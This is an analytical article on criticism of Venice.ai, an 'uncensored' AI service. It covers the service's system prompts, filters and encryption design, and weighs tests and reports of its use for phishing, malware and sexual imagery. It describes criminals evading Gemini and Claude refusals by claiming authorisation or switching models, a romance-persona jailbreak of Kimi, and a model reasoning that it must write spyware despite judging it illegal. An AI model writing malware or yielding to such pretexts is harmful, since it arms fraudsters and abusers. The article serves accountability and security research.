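# Criticism of Venice.ai's content policies and reports of its misuse

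## What Venice.ai offers and what it restricts

Venice.ai is a commercial service that provides AI models for writing text and code and for making images, video and audio. The company markets it as private and "uncensored". It says it keeps no record of conversations, and it removes many of the restrictions found in ChatGPT and similar products. Erik Voorhees, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur behind the ShapeShift exchange, launched it in May 2024 with Jesse Proudman, who had earlier sold a cloud company to IBM. Voorhees says its purpose is to protect people's use of AI from surveillance and censorship. Critics object to the features the company advertises. In May 2025 the mobile-security firm Certo reported that Venice.ai would, on request, write phishing emails (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access) and malicious code designed to harm or spy on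 its target.

On 1 July 2026 Venice announced its first outside funding, $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), the company had more than 3.5 million registered users and about 45 employees, up from roughly 15 a year before, and had become profitable in the first quarter. The user and profit figures are the company's own, and the count of registered users includes people who signed up once and never returned. Venice earns money from subscriptions and from paid access to its API, which lets other software send requests to the models. It also issues a cryptocurrency, VVV, which developers can lock up in exchange for computing capacity. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reported that the investors also received some VVV.

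A company that hosts AI models can restrict their output at four points. The first is training, where a developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The second is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The third is filtering, where the host screens the user's request or the model's answer. People in the field call these first three measures safeguards. The fourth is account enforcement, where the host writes rules for its customers, monitors their accounts and closes the ones that break the rules. Venice's approach differs at each point, and some of it has changed since Certo's report.

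### Models and their instructions

Most of what Venice offers was made by other companies. Venice said in *API Spec*, its 2025 developer documentation, that it used only "open-source" models. These were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them, and they included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such models come with any refusals their developers trained into them, but anyone who has the parameters can remove those refusals with further training.

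Venice Uncensored 1.1 is a model of that altered kind. Venice released it jointly with Dolphin, a maker of uncensored models (models trained, altered or instructed to refuse few or no requests), and built it on a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. *Venice, Wyoming*, a thoroughly hostile blog post by Ludditus from mid-2025, preserves the sales description's claim of a "remarkably low 2.20% censorship refusal rate". The description did not say which questions produced that figure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would refuse to write ransomware, for example.

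One of Venice's image models was a version of FLUX, an open-weight image generator, with a LoRA, a small set of extra trained weights that removed much of the original's restriction on sexual imagery. A slider set the LoRA's strength. The model was supposed to behave almost like ordinary FLUX at the lowest setting and to be least restricted at the highest. But the image editor Venice offered the same year, which alters pictures that users upload, ran on a different version of FLUX. Venice told developers that this version blocked explicit sexual imagery, sexualised minors, adults made to look like children, and real-world violence or gore.

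Venice has since dropped its policy of offering only open-weight models. By July 2026 the service routed requests to more than 200 models, some of them proprietary. *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026), a revision of Venice's documentation proposed in February 2026, listed Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 among the models that outside providers run. Venice has no access to those models' parameters, so it cannot train away their refusals. Claude on Venice.ai is therefore much more restricted than Venice Uncensored, and a test of "Venice.ai" means little unless the tester names the model.

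Venice departs furthest from common practice in its use of the system prompt. Other services use it largely to restrict a model's behaviour. Venice told developers in 2025 that its default prompts were meant to ensure "uncensored and natural model responses". Venice placed developers' own instructions after its defaults, and developers could remove the defaults with a single setting in the request.

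In about October 2025, an anonymous user posted a complaint on Venice.ai's feedback board titled *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*. The user said the models were working under a system message that prohibited sexually explicit content involving minors and required them to deny requests "inciting or involving violence". The user accepted that the ban on content involving minors might stay but wanted everything else allowed, and accused the company of misrepresenting its product. About seven months later, the post was still marked "New Submission".

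This evidence is weak, partly because the user did not reproduce the message. People often learn about a hidden system prompt by asking the model, which may garble the text or make it up. Users also can't easily tell a refusal that Meta trained into Llama from one caused by Venice's instructions. But the complaint is plausible because it is consistent with a refusal rate above zero and an editor that blocks whole categories of pictures. How uncensored Venice.ai is depends a good deal on what the customer selects.

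### Safe Mode

Venice's content filter has gone by several names. Venice's *Change Log* (2025) for 8 February introduced "Safe Venice", an account-wide mode meant as a parental control. Paying users could turn it on with a four-digit PIN, which was then required to turn it off. The mode hid chat characters classed as adult and filtered adult content from image generation. At the end of that month, Venice's *Change Log* (2025) added that uncensored image models would be hidden from the menu when Safe Mode was on. By about January 2026, the help centre was calling what appears to be the same filter the Mature Filter. Jack explained in *How do I disable the Mature Filter?* that users with a paid Pro account could turn it off in their preferences.

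Developers had their own on/off setting, safe_mode. Venice set it to "false" in the sample image request it published for them in 2025, which asked for a sunset over a mountain range.

The filter seems to have applied only to images, not text. In a 2025 feature request titled *expanding safe venice mode to include llm inputsoutputs*, a customer asked Venice to extend it "beyond images" to users' prompts and the models' answers. AirDroid's *Is Venice AI Safe?*, a guide for parents, describes a later test of the free version, where users cannot turn the filter off. The tester could still discuss sexual topics and fantasy scenarios. AirDroid sells parental-control software and so has a commercial interest in worrying parents, but anyone with a browser can repeat the test.

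Venice's change logs describe Safe Mode as a filter for adult material, so it has little bearing on requests for phishing or malicious code. Someone who asks for a keylogger, a program that records what its victim types, has to get past the model's training and the system prompt, but turning Safe Mode on or off makes no obvious difference.

### The path of a request

Venice's privacy design determines what else the company could do about such a user. When someone types a question into the Venice.ai web page, the browser stores the conversation history locally and sends the question over an encrypted connection to a proxy, a relay server that Venice operates. The proxy forwards the question to a graphics processor in a data centre, which runs the model and processes the question in plain text. The answer streams back through the proxy to the browser. Venice says that neither the proxy nor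 the processor keeps a copy.

Venice.ai keeps the conversation history on the user's device, but the AI runs on machines that belong to somebody else. *Welcome to Venice*, a company page from when it claimed just over a million users, acknowledged that each outside supplier of processors could see the text of a specific conversation, though not the user's identity or full history.

Venice has been less careful in its help centre. The article *Where do you save my personal information and conversation of data?* says that the prompt information in the browser is never shared with Venice's servers, and *Who can access my data and chat conversations?* says that "no one at Venice and no third party can access your chats". Both statements are defensible for the stored history but wrong for a request in transit. The November 2026 version of Venice's developer guide *TEE & E2EE Models* says that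 a request reaches the company's API as plain text unless the customer uses end-to-end encryption.

For proprietary models, Venice removes the user's account data and IP address and forwards the prompt to the provider under its own credentials, so the provider sees Venice as the customer. The provider's retention rules then apply. Aquino's draft listed these as up to 30 days for Anthropic and OpenAI, 55 days for Google and 90 days for MiniMax. The prompt itself can still identify the user, for example if they paste in a letter signed with their name.

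On 18 March 2026 Venice added two encrypted modes, which run on hardware from NEAR AI Cloud and Phala Network, as AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves* reported. Both depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that shields a computation from whoever operates the machine. The hardware also signs a certificate of the code inside, which the customer can check before sending anything. By June 2026 Venice's *Privacy* page sorted the models into four modes:

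| Mode | Who handles the prompt in plain text |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice's proxy, then an outside provider that does not learn the user's Venice identity |
| Private | Venice's proxy, then a processor whose operator has agreed by contract to retain nothing |
| TEE | Venice's servers, then the sealed environment |
| End-to-end encrypted (E2EE) | The sealed environment only |

In the E2EE mode, the customer's software checks the certificate, encrypts the message with a key that belongs to the sealed environment, and sends it through Venice. The environment decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the customer. As of November 2026, this mode worked only with text models and did not support features such as web search and memory, which need readable text outside the sealed environment.

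In the encrypted mode, a filter on Venice's proxy cannot read the content, so the only remaining restrictions are those inside the sealed environment, chiefly the model's own training. A 31 March 2026 addition to the draft documentation listed an encrypted version of Venice Uncensored among its examples. Based on that listing, a customer could use the model that Venice advertises for its low refusal rate in the mode in which Venice sees the least.

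A reported flaw casts some doubt on how little Venice sees. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the flaw, which a security researcher called KTibow reported in November. The sealed environment encrypts its answer with whatever key accompanies the request, but that key travels in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites each time. An insider, or an intruder on the server, could therefore substitute their own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. KTibow's report describes a possible attack and is no evidence that Venice has read anyone's answers. But the privacy of answers in this mode has depended partly on Venice's good conduct, even though the encryption was supposed to remove the need to trust the company.

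### Enforcing rules without the chats

Venice's terms of service are a contract between the user and a company registered in Wyoming. The terms can give Venice grounds to close an account, but Venice doesn't keep chats, so it has to find some other way to identify which accounts to close.

Outside its end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) mode, Venice.ai could scan messages and block them without saving them, because the text crosses its servers in readable form. In July 2026 the company told SiliconANGLE that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. The article does not specify what they are or whether they include such scanning.

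Venice keeps data about each request. It lists account or wallet identifiers, IP addresses, device information, times, the model chosen and the amount of text processed, and gives abuse prevention as one of the uses. Aquino's draft adds a log of events such as sign-ins, deleted chats and changes to the filter. The company could learn from this data that an account switched off the filter one evening and then sent several hundred requests to an uncensored image model, but not what the pictures showed. It could also detect someone flooding the service with automated requests, but it could not distinguish a single request for a convincing phishing email from one for a cover letter.

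Venice could also learn of misuse through outside complaints, but these would be harder to investigate than on a service that stores conversations. If a victim or the police brought Venice a fraudulent email, the company would have no saved copy to compare it with. Some of the outside providers do keep prompts for a time, and OpenAI and Google do so specifically to monitor abuse, according to Aquino's draft. But these providers can identify the sender only as Venice, so tracing a prompt to a person would require Venice's cooperation and a match on the time of the request.

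Even a successful match may not identify anyone, and a banned user could return within minutes. The draft described people using the service without an account, in which case Venice records a time zone, a browser type and an IP address. It advised customers who wanted more privacy to use a VPN to hide their IP address and sign up with a disposable email. By November 2026, developers could also pay for each request from a cryptocurrency wallet without an account.

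## Tests and reports of malicious code and phishing

When Certo published its tests in May 2025, a Venice.ai subscription cost $18 a month. Taylor describes four requests in *Unleashed AI*, and Venice.ai fulfilled all of them.

### Certo's four requests

Certo first asked for a phishing email. Within seconds Venice.ai produced one in the style of a bank alert, without the grammar mistakes and odd phrasing that often reveal a scam. A criminal would only have had to add a link. Taylor thought the email "could fool even cautious users", but she doesn't mention testing it on users.

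Certo then asked for a Windows keylogger and got a complete program, plus advice on making it harder to notice. It next asked for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Venice.ai wrote the program in Python on the first attempt and included a ransom note, along with a warning to use the code ethically. Finally, Certo asked for an Android app that would secretly record sound through the phone's microphone and send the recordings to someone else. Taylor calls the result "near-complete".

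Taylor based her most serious accusation, that Venice had engineered the service "to prioritize obedience over ethics", on the Android test. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Venice.ai displayed this text to the user. By Taylor's account, the text described the request as being for something illegal and unethical, went over the model's instructions and concluded that the model had to comply anyway. The instructions included answering any query "even if it's offensive or harmful".

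Taylor may well be right about the instruction, which fits what Venice told developers about its default system prompt. But a model's written reasoning can be wrong about its instructions. Taylor also notes that users could edit the system prompt, and she doesn't say whether Certo had changed it. The reasoning also doesn't show that the instruction made any difference. Certo could have checked by sending the same request with Venice's default prompt removed. If the model had still written the spyware, the explanation would be its training rather than Venice's instruction.

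Taylor also doesn't name the model or say whether Certo used the free or the paid version. She reports four successes but not the total number of requests, so readers can't calculate a refusal rate. She doesn't describe any attempt to run the code on a test machine. She says the malware requests produced "functional code in each case", but also says a criminal would need to make "a few tweaks" to the ransomware.

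The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker still. Taylor shows no test to support her claim that the Android request would have met "a firm refusal" there. ChatGPT probably would have refused a request worded as bluntly as Certo's, but that would not show how a persistent user would have fared.

Certo also sells software that detects spyware on phones, and it advertises that software partway through the report, telling readers that Venice.ai makes malicious apps easy to build and "Certo makes it easy to detect them". This is a reason to discount the report's more dramatic language, but not to suspect that Certo faked the screenshots. The screenshots are decent evidence for the narrower claim that in 2025 someone could ask Venice.ai for malicious code in plain words, without any trickery, and get an answer that at least looked like what they had asked for.

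### Measuring whether the output works

Researchers at Indiana University had already tried to measure the quality of such output. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 AI tools that people had set up for cybercrime in 2023. Fourteen were services for sale on underground markets and forums, and the other 198 were chatbots on the public hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT. The team obtained nine of the 14 services.

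The researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements and submitted each one to every service three times. For malicious code, they first checked whether the answer contained any code in the right format, then whether it compiled, meaning a computer could accept it as a valid program. Finally, they submitted the code that compiled to VirusTotal, a site that runs files past many antivirus scanners. Each figure below is a share of all the answers to the code requests, so an answer that failed one check also counts as a failure in the later columns.

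| Service | Contained code | Compiled | Compiled and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | 78% | 67% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | 100% | 65% | 63% |
| FreedomGPT | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| XXXGPT | 14% | 5% | 5% |

FreedomGPT is probably the most similar of these to Venice.ai, since it ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2. It produced code nine times out of ten, but only about a fifth of its answers compiled. Certo's report covers only what the first column measures, which is whether the service complies with the request.

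Code that compiles and gets past a scanner may still do nothing harmful. Two security professionals reviewed 30 such samples for Lin and colleagues and found that 26 were malicious. The team also asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Of the 50 programs they got, 22 compiled, but none worked when tested on a target. Most didn't attempt the right kind of attack, and many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. On a training platform full of deliberately vulnerable programs, seven of 39 exploits worked, including some from XXXGPT, the worst performer in the table.

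For phishing emails, the researchers replaced the compiling test with a readability score and the antivirus scanners with a spam filter. Of the emails from WolfGPT, the best of the nine services, 67% passed every check, and no other service got above 27%. The researchers then showed a mix of emails to 83 people, who identified 78% of the AI-written phishing emails but only 69% of the phishing emails that criminals had sent before GPT-3.5 came out. These readers were on their guard, as they also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, and the researchers had removed the sender addresses and links that people normally rely on. Still, the AI-written emails were less convincing than the older ones, which is a reason to want evidence for Taylor's remark about cautious users.

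The models behind the 2023 services were far weaker than those Venice.ai offered in 2025, and weaker still than today's, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for Venice.ai. No one appears to have published the same checks on Venice.ai's output, so the share of its malicious code that works is unknown.

### How the story spread

Infosecurity Magazine's *Uncensored AI Tool Raises Cybersecurity Alarms* (2025) appeared on 20 May. The security site GBHackers followed on 23 May, according to Ground News (2025), and KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (2025) came out on 3 June. CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* reported the same story. Infosecurity Magazine, KnowBe4 and CPO Magazine all relied on Certo's results and ran no tests of their own, so their articles add no new evidence.

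Some of the claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. Taylor wrote that Venice.ai removes "most" built-in safeguards, while iHLS's *Cybercriminals' New Favorite AI Tool* described it as having "all safety barriers deliberately removed". Infosecurity Magazine called the ransomware "fully functional", although it had needed a few tweaks. KnowBe4, which sells security-awareness training, quoted Certo at length and closed with its advice to educate users about scams.

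CPO Magazine gave the most measured account of the malware, describing the code as basic and the chatbot as far from automating every step of an attack. It also noted that Venice doesn't market the service to criminals. But it wrongly said that Venice.ai used "jailbroken" versions of leading commercial models, meaning models prompted to bypass their safeguards. Venice was running open-weight models at the time.

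The price comparison is also open to some doubt. Taylor compared Venice's $18 a month with the price of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals, which she said cost hundreds or thousands of euros. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the comparison in dollars. Lin and colleagues had found the two chatbots advertised at €109 and €90 a month. When the team paid, neither seller gave them access, and forum users complained of the same thing. Venice.ai was cheaper, but some of the offers it was compared with may have been scams.

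Certo's report also quotes several experts. None of the quotations mentions Venice.ai, though a quick reader could easily assume they are about it. Katalin Parti, a cybercrime researcher at Virginia Tech, and her colleague Julia Feerrar were talking about AI tools in general. The FBI agent Robert Tripp was warning about AI-written scams in a 2024 alert. The security firm SlashNext was describing its tests of WormGPT when it called the results "unsettling".

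Certo's report and the articles by Infosecurity Magazine, KnowBe4 and CPO Magazine include no comment from Venice and don't say whether anyone asked for one. The company is not known to have replied directly to Certo.

### Evidence of use by criminals

Taylor's headline says that hackers "embrace" Venice.ai. Her evidence is a screenshot of someone promoting it on a hacking forum and a few quoted lines, including one from a user who shared the link and praised a service that "doesn't spy on you". She doesn't say how many such posts she found, or quote anyone describing a crime committed with Venice.ai. The quoted lines resemble Venice's own advertising. They are evidence that some people on hacking forums were interested in the service or wanted to interest others in it.

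The only public incident report that appears to name Venice.ai came a year later. In May 2026 TrendAI, the research group of the security company Trend Micro, found the exposed working files of a Russian-speaking fraudster it calls bandcampro. Posing as a patriotic American veteran, he ran a channel with about 17,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram and used it to promote cryptocurrency scams to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. According to TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, he broke into 29 website administrator accounts and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet.

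Google's Gemini did nearly all of the AI work. It wrote the posts, managed the servers and guessed at victims' passwords after the fraudster claimed to be an authorised security tester. He used Venice.ai for a chatbot that posed as a terminal of a secret new financial system that many QAnon followers believe in. Users got three free questions a day and earned more by recruiting others. The fraudster hoped to draw in 5,000 active users and then profit from a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which insiders talk up the price of an asset and then sell it.

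Even this modest role is uncertain, because TrendAI attributes the chatbot to Venice.ai in its introduction but to Gemini in its key findings, and the chatbot wasn't working when the researchers examined it. If the introduction is right, a criminal used Venice.ai as bait in a fraud, not for anything Certo had tested. Lyons (2026) reported in The Register article *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree* that neither Google nor Venice responded to requests for comment. No indictment naming Venice.ai has come to light.

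TrendAI later examined 200 logs of the same man's sessions with Gemini, from 19 March to 21 April 2026. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes how Gemini moved the control server for his botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to a new machine in six minutes. Gemini refused some requests, including one for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to other tasks. This is surprising because he was apparently connecting a chatbot to an uncensored service in those same weeks. However, the logs cover only Gemini, so he could have taken a refused request to Venice.ai without leaving a trace in them.

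His preference for a mainstream model fits what Trend Micro has found elsewhere. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho surveyed the underground market at the end of 2025 and concluded that criminals mostly jailbreak commercial models and rarely build or host their own. They judged all the publicly downloadable uncensored models they knew of to be weaker than a customised Gemini. Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on its own machines, but the evidence suggested that it was secretly passing requests to Google or another large provider. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports a similar discovery from August 2026 that Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to criminals, was reselling access to Grok.

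A survey of underground sellers is a poor way to find Venice.ai's customers, however, because someone who wants to use it for fraud can subscribe on the open web. The finding gives some idea of what criminals like to use, but much less of how many use Venice.ai.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco Talos, another security research group, describes prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini left on criminals' own machines. The criminals usually got past a model's safeguards by saying they had permission. This weakens Certo's view that mainstream services are a firm barrier, at least for people willing to lie. One criminal did abandon a restricted model for an uncensored version, which carried out the task without objection, but Biasini doesn't name either model. Cisco Talos' earlier *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* described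 the uncensored model WhiteRabbitNeo as popular with cybercriminals. Criminals do therefore use uncensored models, although the published cases involving Venice.ai are limited to one chatbot.

CPO Magazine expected such tools to give more attackers basic competence. The Talos logs partly support this, since novices built malicious programs with AI. But those programs had limited functions, and the novices could do little to improve them, while skilled users got far more out of the same kind of tools. A beginner with Certo's ransomware script might well get stuck on the few tweaks it needed.

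The clearest example of a criminal switching providers because of a refusal comes from the security company Rapid7. Its *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) reconstructs a cryptocurrency fraud from a server that its operator had left open to the public. He sent phishing emails about invented support cases, followed up with phone calls, and steered people towards fake wallet apps that stole their recovery phrases. Claude had helped him clean up a list of about 100,000 Polish phone numbers and run scripts that checked which numbers belonged to cryptocurrency accounts, but it declined when he asked it to disguise the code of a fake wallet app.

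He then tried the job with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi also resisted parts of it, so he pasted in a long jailbreak prompt that gave the model a new identity and a fictional romance with him. The prompt still contained labels written for Claude. Rapid7 could not establish whether Kimi then complied.

This case partly supports Certo's argument, because a man who changes providers after a refusal is an obvious customer for a service that seldom refuses. But Rapid7 doesn't mention Venice.ai, and he went to another model with safeguards even though Certo's findings had been public for more than a year. The recovered files don't show why. He may not have known about Venice.ai, or he may have thought its models weren't good enough.

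The shortage of cases is also weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a phishing email carries no label showing which model wrote it, and Venice keeps no conversations to search. Companies that do monitor their users find plenty of abuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes operations over six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude. Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, which must partly explain why Claude has a long record of documented misuse and Venice.ai a short one. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains, but it can't explain all of it, because Talos, Rapid7 and TrendAI got their evidence from the criminals' own files and found mostly mainstream models there too.

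## Evidence about harmful images

All four of Certo's requests were for text or code. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of Venice.ai's image tools, and no news report appears to describe an investigation, lawsuit or regulator's action over its image or video tools. Court files or a regulator's records could include a case that the press hasn't reported. For now, the concern about harmful images from Venice.ai is an inference from what the company allows and what people have done with similar tools.

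Critics often group together four kinds of image that the law treats differently. Sexual images of adults are lawful in many countries if the people in them are fictional or have consented. Non-consensual intimate images are sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent, including those AI produces from an ordinary photograph. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and many jurisdictions ban AI-made versions too. Deceptive or violent images, such as a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe, may be lawful or unlawful depending on their use.

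### What Venice allows and blocks

Venice allows adult images and advertises that it does. In its *API reference*, Venice offers developers image generation "without restrictive content policies". According to the November 2026 version of *Image generation*, another Venice page for developers, the service blurs images it classes as adult unless the developer turns the blur off. Developers can do this without a paid subscription, and Venice offers them several models designed for adult images. In the web app, however, only paying users can turn off the filter. Venice's terms allow users aged 13 to 17 with a parent's consent, but AirDroid created an account with an email address and encountered no age check.

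In July 2026 Venice's blog compared six "unrestricted" image generators. According to the summary in Plushcap's *Best Unrestricted AI Image Generators (2026)* (2026), Venice ranked itself the best hosted choice for people who wanted permissive adult content and recommended ComfyUI, which runs on the user's own computer, to those who wanted the most control. Venice described Grok's image generator as less restrictive than other mainstream services but still subject to its owner's policies. It also reminded readers that legal prohibitions still applied. The comparison is advertising, so it is poor evidence of how Venice.ai performs against the others, though it strongly suggests that Venice treats loose restrictions on sexual images as a selling point.

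Venice seems to block CSAM, at least in some places. An anonymous customer's bug report, *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only*, quotes a message that the chosen model was "tuned for adult content and cannot generate images that may include children". The customer complained that the filter also blocked requests that explicitly described adults, and had no obvious reason to invent the wording.

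It is unknown how often such a filter misses requests it should catch, and outsiders can't easily find out. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain that strict US laws against possessing and viewing CSAM make it hard even for AI companies to test whether their own models produce it. They support a proposal by Stanford researchers to give good-faith testers legal immunity. An outside firm that tested Venice.ai for CSAM the way Certo tested it for ransomware could be committing a crime if Venice.ai produced the material.

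Non-consensual intimate images are harder to filter because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. Venice's 2025 image editor avoided the problem by blocking all explicit images. By November 2026 the rules varied by editing model, and Venice was directing developers who needed "uncensored editing" to a particular model, on a page that doesn't mention consent. This change matters more for real people than the blur setting does, because an editor starts from a photograph that the customer uploads.

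Some limits on editing remain. In *Learn the difference between mainstream photo editing and stop blocking content*, a paying customer complained in 2026 that an update had begun rejecting edits to film covers, including a cover without nudity for a mainstream 1991 film. But it isn't clear whether the uncensored editor would block a request to undress a stranger in a photograph. Researchers could test this with photographs of consenting adults, which would avoid the legal problem that hampers tests for CSAM.

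There is less evidence about deceptive and violent images. The 2025 editor blocked real-world violence and gore, but the current blur setting covers only adult content, and Venice's image guide has no rule about faked photographs of events. Venice's *Why are my videos being blocked?* attributes blocked videos to the policies of the outside models, "not Venice", and mentions Sora and Veo as particularly strict.

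Venice could learn something about misuse from its own image moderation. It has to classify adult images before returning them so that it can blur them. It also tells developers that some moderation decisions produce a blacked-out image, and that they can check for a violation in the data sent with the response. Venice could count those violations without keeping the images, but it is not known to have published such a count.

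### What Grok's figures measure

The best-known figures on AI undressing concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear nearly or fully undressed. Users could make these requests in a public reply to the person they wanted to harass, and the altered picture would appear in the same thread.

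DiResta and Szóka report that requests reached 6,700 an hour by some researchers' estimates. They also cite AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, which estimated that 53% of the images Grok's account generated contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people presented as women. AI Forensics also estimated that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

DiResta and Szóka don't say how the researchers arrived at the hourly figure, or give the size or dates of AI Forensics' sample. The hourly figure seems to be a peak, so it can't be multiplied into a monthly total. "Minimal attire" describes clothing, so the 53% may include invented characters and people who asked for pictures of themselves. The age estimate is based on appearance and includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. AI Forensics counted images from Grok's account on X, but some of the most extreme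 requests reportedly went through Grok's separate website. The figures are good evidence that many people will use an undressing tool when it is free and easy to reach, but they don't measure the number of victims.

xAI first responded by limiting image generation to paying users. It announced technical measures against sexualised images of women and children a full two weeks after the controversy began, and some users said they could still get round them. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found such images still on the platform.

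None of these figures can be scaled down to estimate misuse of Venice.ai. Grok had X's audience and posted its pictures where the victim and everyone else in the conversation could see them, while Venice.ai sends a picture to one customer, whose browser stores it. Researchers could collect Grok's output from public posts, but Venice.ai has no public feed to sample. An image posted elsewhere may not show which service made it, as is also true of phishing emails.

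This difference also affects comparisons between services. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that most of the attacks were linked to Grok. An image is much easier to link to a chatbot that posts it under its own name than to a service that delivers it privately.

### Open-weight image models and the Anderegg case

Venice.ai's image models have more in common with the open-weight models that people run themselves. Dataconomy reported that the service launched with Stable Diffusion, one of the best known of these. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers found that a majority of the models would generate non-consensual deepfakes, presumably meaning a majority of those they tested, since many models on the site don't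 make images at all.

Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University studied requests that users posted on another site, Civitai, for images or LoRA add-ons. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, more than half of the requests they observed were for sexually explicit content, and 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs. Venice.ai doesn't accept customers' own LoRA files through its API, so most of what people seeking deepfakes requested on Civitai would be of no use to them there.

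People who want to make fake nude images of a classmate or colleague have many alternatives to Venice.ai. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes explicit image and video generators disguised as apps for pet portraits, language lessons and fitness. Some people who want such images may prefer Venice.ai to a disguised app, but the investigation doesn't measure whether they do.

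The most important US prosecution over open-weight image models is the case against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer arrested in 2024. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many depicting child sexual abuse. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a minor. They concede that the images in the charges don't show real children.

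The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, agreed with him. Its opinion, published in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), relies on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The Court later made an exception for sexual images of real children, because banning possession helps protect the victims. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it declined to extend that reasoning to images made without a real child.

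The government argued that offenders could use AI-made images to groom children, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who possess pictures of real abuse. The judges had some sympathy but held that the Supreme Court had already rejected both arguments. Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance, since AI images are now much more realistic than anything available in 2002.

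The ruling protects only possession at home of obscene images that depict no actual child, not making or sending them. DiResta and Szóka note that several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect images made by altering pictures of real children. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, holding that obscenity is unprotected whether or not the children are real. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

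Anderegg allegedly ran the model himself, without a hosting company, so his case is not direct evidence of how people use Venice.ai. It does show how such images are discovered. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported a message, and the police traced the account to him. If he had kept the pictures on his laptop, Meta would have had nothing to report. Images made on Venice.ai and kept in the customer's browser would be similarly hard to discover until someone shared them or the police seized the device.

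### The law on generating images without publishing them

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 mainly targets the publication of non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. It makes knowingly publishing them a crime and, since May 2026, has required online platforms to remove them quickly when a victim reports them. DiResta and Szóka read it as a law for social networks that host such images, not for AI providers. On that reading, a Venice.ai customer who posted a fake nude of a colleague could be prosecuted, and the site hosting it would have to remove it once the colleague reported it, but Venice would have no duty under the act for generating it.

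US authorities can act more easily against a website that publishes images than against a private image generator. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people. Bragg could cite the published pictures and the people in them. A prosecutor bringing a similar case against a private generator would first have to find out what its customers had made.

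Companies that only generate images still face some legal risk. Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover content that a company helps to create. DiResta and Szóka argue that Grok helps to create the images it alters, and the same argument seems to apply to Venice.ai's editor. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the developers of an undressing app under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission could also accuse a company of deceiving customers if it promised to keep out abusive images and didn't, although a company that advertises few restrictions makes fewer such promises.

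The law on obscene images of children is stricter. The Seventh Circuit noted in Anderegg's case that the right to possess obscene material at home doesn't include a right to have someone else supply it, so a company that sent such images to a customer couldn't rely on that right. But the production and distribution charges against Anderegg require proof that he acted "knowingly", and prosecutors might struggle to prove that about a company whose staff never see the pictures.

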